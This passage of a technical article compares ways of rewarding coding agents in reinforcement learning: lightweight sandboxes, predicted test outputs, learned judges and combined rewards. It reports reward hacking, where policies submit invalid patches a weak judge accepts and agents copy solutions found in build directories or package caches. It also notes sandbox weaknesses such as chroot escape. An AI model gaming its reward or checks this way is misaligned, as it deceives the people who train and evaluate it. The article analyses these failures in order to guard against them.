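|---|---|---|
| Preparing the environment | 89–91 s | 23–24 s |
| Computing the reward | 15–16 s | 10–11 s |
| Average rollout | 342–367 s | 253–291 s |
| 3B model | 5.2% → 8.6% | 5.8% → 9.2% |
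| 7B model | 7.8% → 12.4% | 7.0% → 11.8% |
| SWE-agent's 7B model | 13.4% → 16.4% | 13.4% → 16.8% |

The final scores differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, or three of the 500 tasks, but a benchmark of this size could easily miss a real difference of two or three points.

The container baseline is slow and ran on a single 32-core server. Amazon's nodes created grading containers in about four seconds when they already had the image, so a well-tuned container cluster would probably start sandboxes faster than SWE-MiniSandbox does. SWE-MiniSandbox is more useful to a team without such a cluster, because it runs on the GPU machine's own processor cores and doesn't require permission to manage containers.

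### Too many sandboxes on one node

The developers also tested heavier loads, averaging the first five training steps in each case.

| Sandboxes | Nodes | Preparation, containers | Preparation, SWE-MiniSandbox | Rollout, containers | Rollout, SWE-MiniSandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 67 s | 11 s | 350 s | 228 s |
| 128 | 1 | 87 s | 20 s | 361 s | 236 s |
| 256 | 1 | 124 s | 116 s | 431 s | 551 s |
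| 256 | 2 | 114 s | 21 s | 416 s | 259 s |

With 256 sandboxes on one node, SWE-MiniSandbox lost nearly all of its advantage over containers in preparation time, and its rollouts took 28% longer. Computing the reward took 24 seconds, compared with 17 for containers. The sandboxes shared the node's cores and disk with the training software, while the containers had their own server.

Splitting the same 256 sandboxes between two nodes restored the advantage. A team with similar machines should probably stay near 128 per node, or at least measure what happens above that.

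### Extra passes and weaker isolation

SWE-MiniSandbox and an ordinary container pipeline graded the same patches, which two models had written in ordinary containers. SWE-MiniSandbox accepted every patch that the container pipeline accepted. It also accepted 7 patches from the smaller model and 11 from the larger one that the container pipeline rejected. These were about 9% of the patches it accepted from the smaller model and 5% of those it accepted from the larger one.

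The developers trace these extra passes to known gaps in their set-up. They count nine difficult tasks as passed whatever the patch does, and leave out individual tests, including some that need the network, on other tasks. Nine tasks can't account for all 11 extra passes, so at least two must come from the omitted tests. This problem probably didn't affect the training runs, because they used only tasks that had passed the reference-patch check.

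SWE-MiniSandbox's developers consider it less suitable than containers or virtual machines for untrusted code. It doesn't use the kernel's control groups, which containers use to limit processor time and memory, so one runaway test could slow every rollout on the node. The sandboxes also share some directories, and if those are writable, one agent's changes could affect the others. A process with administrator rights can break out of chroot, which only changes where file paths start.

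*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build on their own earlier code, treats that code as potentially hostile. Its graders run the code under a user account that can't write the reward file or read the expected outputs, and they stop the agent's processes before computing the reward. The same precautions would help in a lightweight sandbox.

Both set-ups in the SWE-MiniSandbox experiments probably ran the tests in the same sandbox where the agent had worked, since computing the reward took less time than preparing an environment. Grading in a fresh sandbox would add about 24 seconds per rollout at the measured speed. It would give the tests a clean copy of the repository and its packages, but not of any shared directories.

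### Predicting what programs would do

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song et al., 2026) goes further and does not run the project's code during training. It replaces the task container with three parts.

- A simple sandbox holds the real repository files but not the project's dependencies. It handles commands that read, search or edit files.
- A *transition model* handles commands that would run the project's code, such as pytest. It predicts the output, the error messages and the exit code.
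- A *reward model* reads the final patch and the tests, writes a predicted test report and gives a reward of 1 only if it predicts that every required test passes.

Keeping real files is sensible because file operations take little compute, and a model that invented a file's contents could badly mislead the agent. Both models also receive the issue, a short analysis of the bug and the reference patch. The agent never sees the patch, but it could indirectly learn some of its contents from the transition model's predictions.

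The training data for both models came from real containers. Sun and colleagues had two stronger models attempt tasks from existing collections and recorded what the commands and tests returned, which produced 26,000 examples for the transition model and 21,000 for the reward model. They then gave each true result to another language model, which wrote reasoning that led to it, so that the transition and reward models could learn to reason before predicting.

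On patches from SWE-bench Verified, the 32-billion-parameter reward model agreed with the real tests 75.4% of the time. About 22% of the patches it accepted were wrong, and it rejected 23% of the correct ones. If its errors were independent, about 90% of groups of eight patches would contain at least one wrong reward, and the average group would contain about two. A 72-billion-parameter version was only slightly better, agreeing with the tests 77.0% of the time.

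Predicted command outputs also make tasks harder to solve. The model MiniMax-M2.1 solved 68.4% of tasks with real outputs, 55.2% with the 32-billion-parameter transition model and 60.2% with the 72-billion-parameter one.

Despite these errors, the trained agents did well when real tests graded their final patches. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B rose from 6.2% to 52.0% on SWE-bench Verified after imitating successful trajectories, and to 55.0% after reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter model rose from 25.6% to 30.0% during reinforcement learning.

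Most of the larger model's improvement came from imitating stronger models. In a direct comparison of that stage, training on 5,700 trajectories from SWE-World gave a score of 52.2%, and training on the same number from containers gave 51.4%. Reinforcement learning added three points, but there is no matching comparison for that stage, so it is unclear how much the policy would have improved with real tests.

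A policy can exploit a weak reward model. In one failed run, Sun and colleagues used a reward model that gave its verdict without reasoning first. Leaving out the reasoning had lowered accuracy from 71.2% to 57.8% in a smaller test. After about 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the policy began submitting short, invalid solutions that the reward model accepted. The main run, whose reward model reasoned first, remained stable.

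### The GPUs behind the predictions

SWE-World replaces cheap CPU cores with expensive GPUs. Its transition and reward models have 33 billion parameters each, according to RUC-AIBOX's *SWE Agent Series* model collection. At two bytes per parameter, each model's weights take about 66 GB. A single request at the maximum length of 128,000 tokens needs roughly another 34 GB for its stored attention state.

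Serving the models on one B200 each would cost about $40 per hour at the list price Amazon's team uses, three to six times the cost of 64 ordinary sandboxes. A busy run might need more GPUs, since many agents would be waiting for predictions at once. For comparison, the AI company Skywork gives an example command that runs its 32-billion-parameter coding model across eight GPUs, with a context of only 32,000 tokens.

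Predicting a command's result is probably also slower than running the command. In the SWE-MiniSandbox experiments, an average command took about a quarter of a second, while a large model has to read the relevant code and write out the whole result. Sun and colleagues left reasoning out of the transition model because it slows predictions further and raised the agent's score by only 0.8 points.

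### A judge that inspects the repository

The Dockerless verifier replaces the tests but not the agent's commands. It needs the issue, the reference patch and the agent's patch.

1. A model writes two to four questions about the fix, such as where it belongs in the code or what else it might break.
2. For each question, a sub-agent searches the repository with read-only commands and returns an answer with evidence from the code.
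3. The model reads the answers and both patches, then outputs 1 for a correct patch or 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the probability it gives to 1, averaged over two separate evaluations.

A single 9-billion-parameter model does all of this. Zeng and colleagues trained it on evaluations that a stronger model, GLM-5, produced for patches from 3,700 issues. They kept only the evaluations whose verdicts matched real test results, so this method also needed containers to prepare its training data.

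Accuracy is measured by *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The verifier reached 81.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 72.1% on a benchmark covering several programming languages. GPT-5.4, used as a judge without special training, reached 75.9% and 59.5% on the same two benchmarks. Inspecting the repository helped only somewhat, since the verifier still scored 78.3% on SWE-bench Verified without any questions.

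The Dockerless verifier can recognise a correct fix that looks different from the reference. In one example from the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent's patch used a different code structure but passed the tests. An earlier verifier from the DeepSWE project scored the patch 0.035 out of 1, while Dockerless scored it 0.996.

Zeng and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning from the same starting model with three sources of reward. The columns show the percentage of tasks solved on three versions of SWE-bench.

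| Reward during training | Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| DeepSWE verifier | 60.6 | 47.3 | 34.1 |
| Dockerless verifier | 62.0 | 50.0 | 35.2 |
| Real tests | 62.4 | 51.3 | 35.7 |

The Dockerless model finished within 1.3 points of the one trained on real tests. But 50 steps of reinforcement learning improved even the test-trained model by only 0.4 to 3.6 points, so a worse reward would have been hard to detect. The runs also differed in more than the reward, because agents in the test-based run worked in full task containers while the others worked in a plain Ubuntu image without the projects' dependencies.

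Four leading models had solve rates 3.0 to 13.9 percentage points lower in that plain image than in the proper task images. In the imitation stage, a model trained on trajectories from full environments scored 7.0 points higher on Rust tasks and 13.3 points higher on C tasks than one trained on trajectories from the plain image. Zeng and colleagues suggest that agents working in those languages learn a lot from compiler errors, which they can't see when the image can't build the project.

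Dockerless takes longer than running the tests, so what it saves is the work of building environments and tests.

### Combining tests with a learned score

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, use a learned reward alongside the tests. Their model reads a whole trajectory and estimates the probability that the agent solved the issue. It has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token, which makes it cheaper to run than an ordinary model of that size. If s is its score, between 0 and 1, the combined reward is

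- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- s if the agent finishes but the patch fails
- s − 0.5 if the agent doesn't finish

A patch that passes can't score below one that fails, so the learned score mainly ranks patches with the same test result. It provides a training signal even when all patches in a group pass or all fail. But algorithms such as GRPO divide by the group's standard deviation, so tiny, meaningless differences in the learned score can become full-sized advantages.

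The policy trained with the combined reward scored 54.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With the learned score alone, the policy improved quickly at first but did less well later in training. The combined reward did best, but it still needs containers to run its tests, so SWE-RM better supports adding a learned score to the tests than replacing them with one.

Choosing a judge is also hard. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of theirs that were almost equally good at picking the best of several patches. Training was steady with one but collapsed with the other. The version that caused the collapse was worse at separating correct from incorrect patches in general, and its scores were poorly *calibrated*, meaning they didn't match the actual chance of being correct. Testing a judge only on how well it picks the best patch could miss both problems.

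### Where the reward comes from

*SWE-PolyVision* (2026), a benchmark for issues that include images, grades each patch in a separate clean container without network access. The table compares the other methods with that standard.

| Method | Source of the reward | Do tests run where the agent couldn't alter anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate grading container | Real tests | Yes |
| SWE-MiniSandbox | Real tests | Probably not in the published runs |
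| SWE-World | Predicted test report | No tests run |
| Dockerless | Model's judgement of the patch | No tests run |
| SWE-RM, combined reward | Real tests and a learned score | Depends on where the trainer runs the tests |

A learned judge can run on a machine that the agent never touches, so leftover processes and altered packages don't affect it. But the agent still produces the judge's input, which is the patch or, for SWE-RM, the whole trajectory. If a misleading style of patch gets high scores, training makes that style more common.

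*Maco-RL* (2026) trains one model on several kinds of agent tasks. Its language-model grader penalised invalid tool calls too little, which contributed to repeated collapses in the reward. Training became stable after the developers strengthened the execution checks, shortened the rollouts and ended any rollout that contained a malformed call, giving it zero reward.

Real tests can also reward the wrong behaviour. In an early *Maco-RL* run, agents found copies of the solution in places such as build directories and package caches. On one set of tasks, this happened in 43% of the trajectories that earned a reward. A copied fix would pass the tests even in a fresh grading container because the code is correct.

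*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, argues that tests are relatively hard to fool but check only a small part of what a user wants, while language-model judges can assess more but become easier to exploit as the policy improves. The team kept real tests, added a model to filter out badly specified tasks, and monitored how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks solved by cheating fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, and the share solved legitimately rose from 40.2% to 60.5%.

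### Tasks that nobody can build

The best argument for a learned judge is that many projects have no working environment. Old dependencies disappear, private code may need internal services, and some projects have few tests. Sun and colleagues collected 16,600 tasks from 3,763 repositories without building any of them. SWE-rebench, which requires working containers, has 6,500 tasks from 1,429 repositories. Zeng and colleagues make the same argument about private and legacy code.

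However, neither team tested reinforcement learning on such projects. Sun and colleagues used their new tasks for imitation but ran reinforcement learning on three collections that already have containers. Zeng and colleagues also used tasks with runnable tests, which they needed for their comparison. Both judges also require a reference patch, so an unsolved issue in a private repository wouldn't be enough.

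When a task already has a working image, replacing its tests with a judge seems hard to justify. Sandboxes are cheap compared with GPUs, and starting grading containers took only a small share of the learner's time in Amazon's runs. Removing that overhead is a poor reason to accept a reward model that is wrong on a quarter of patches. SWE-MiniSandbox is a more reasonable way to save resources because it keeps the tests. The paper suggests using containers only for tasks with special system requirements.

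For projects that can't run, even an unreliable judge may be better than no reward. A team could mix those projects with tasks that have tests, and regularly compare the judge's verdicts on the tested tasks with the test results. If the two began to diverge during training, the policy might be learning to exploit the judge.
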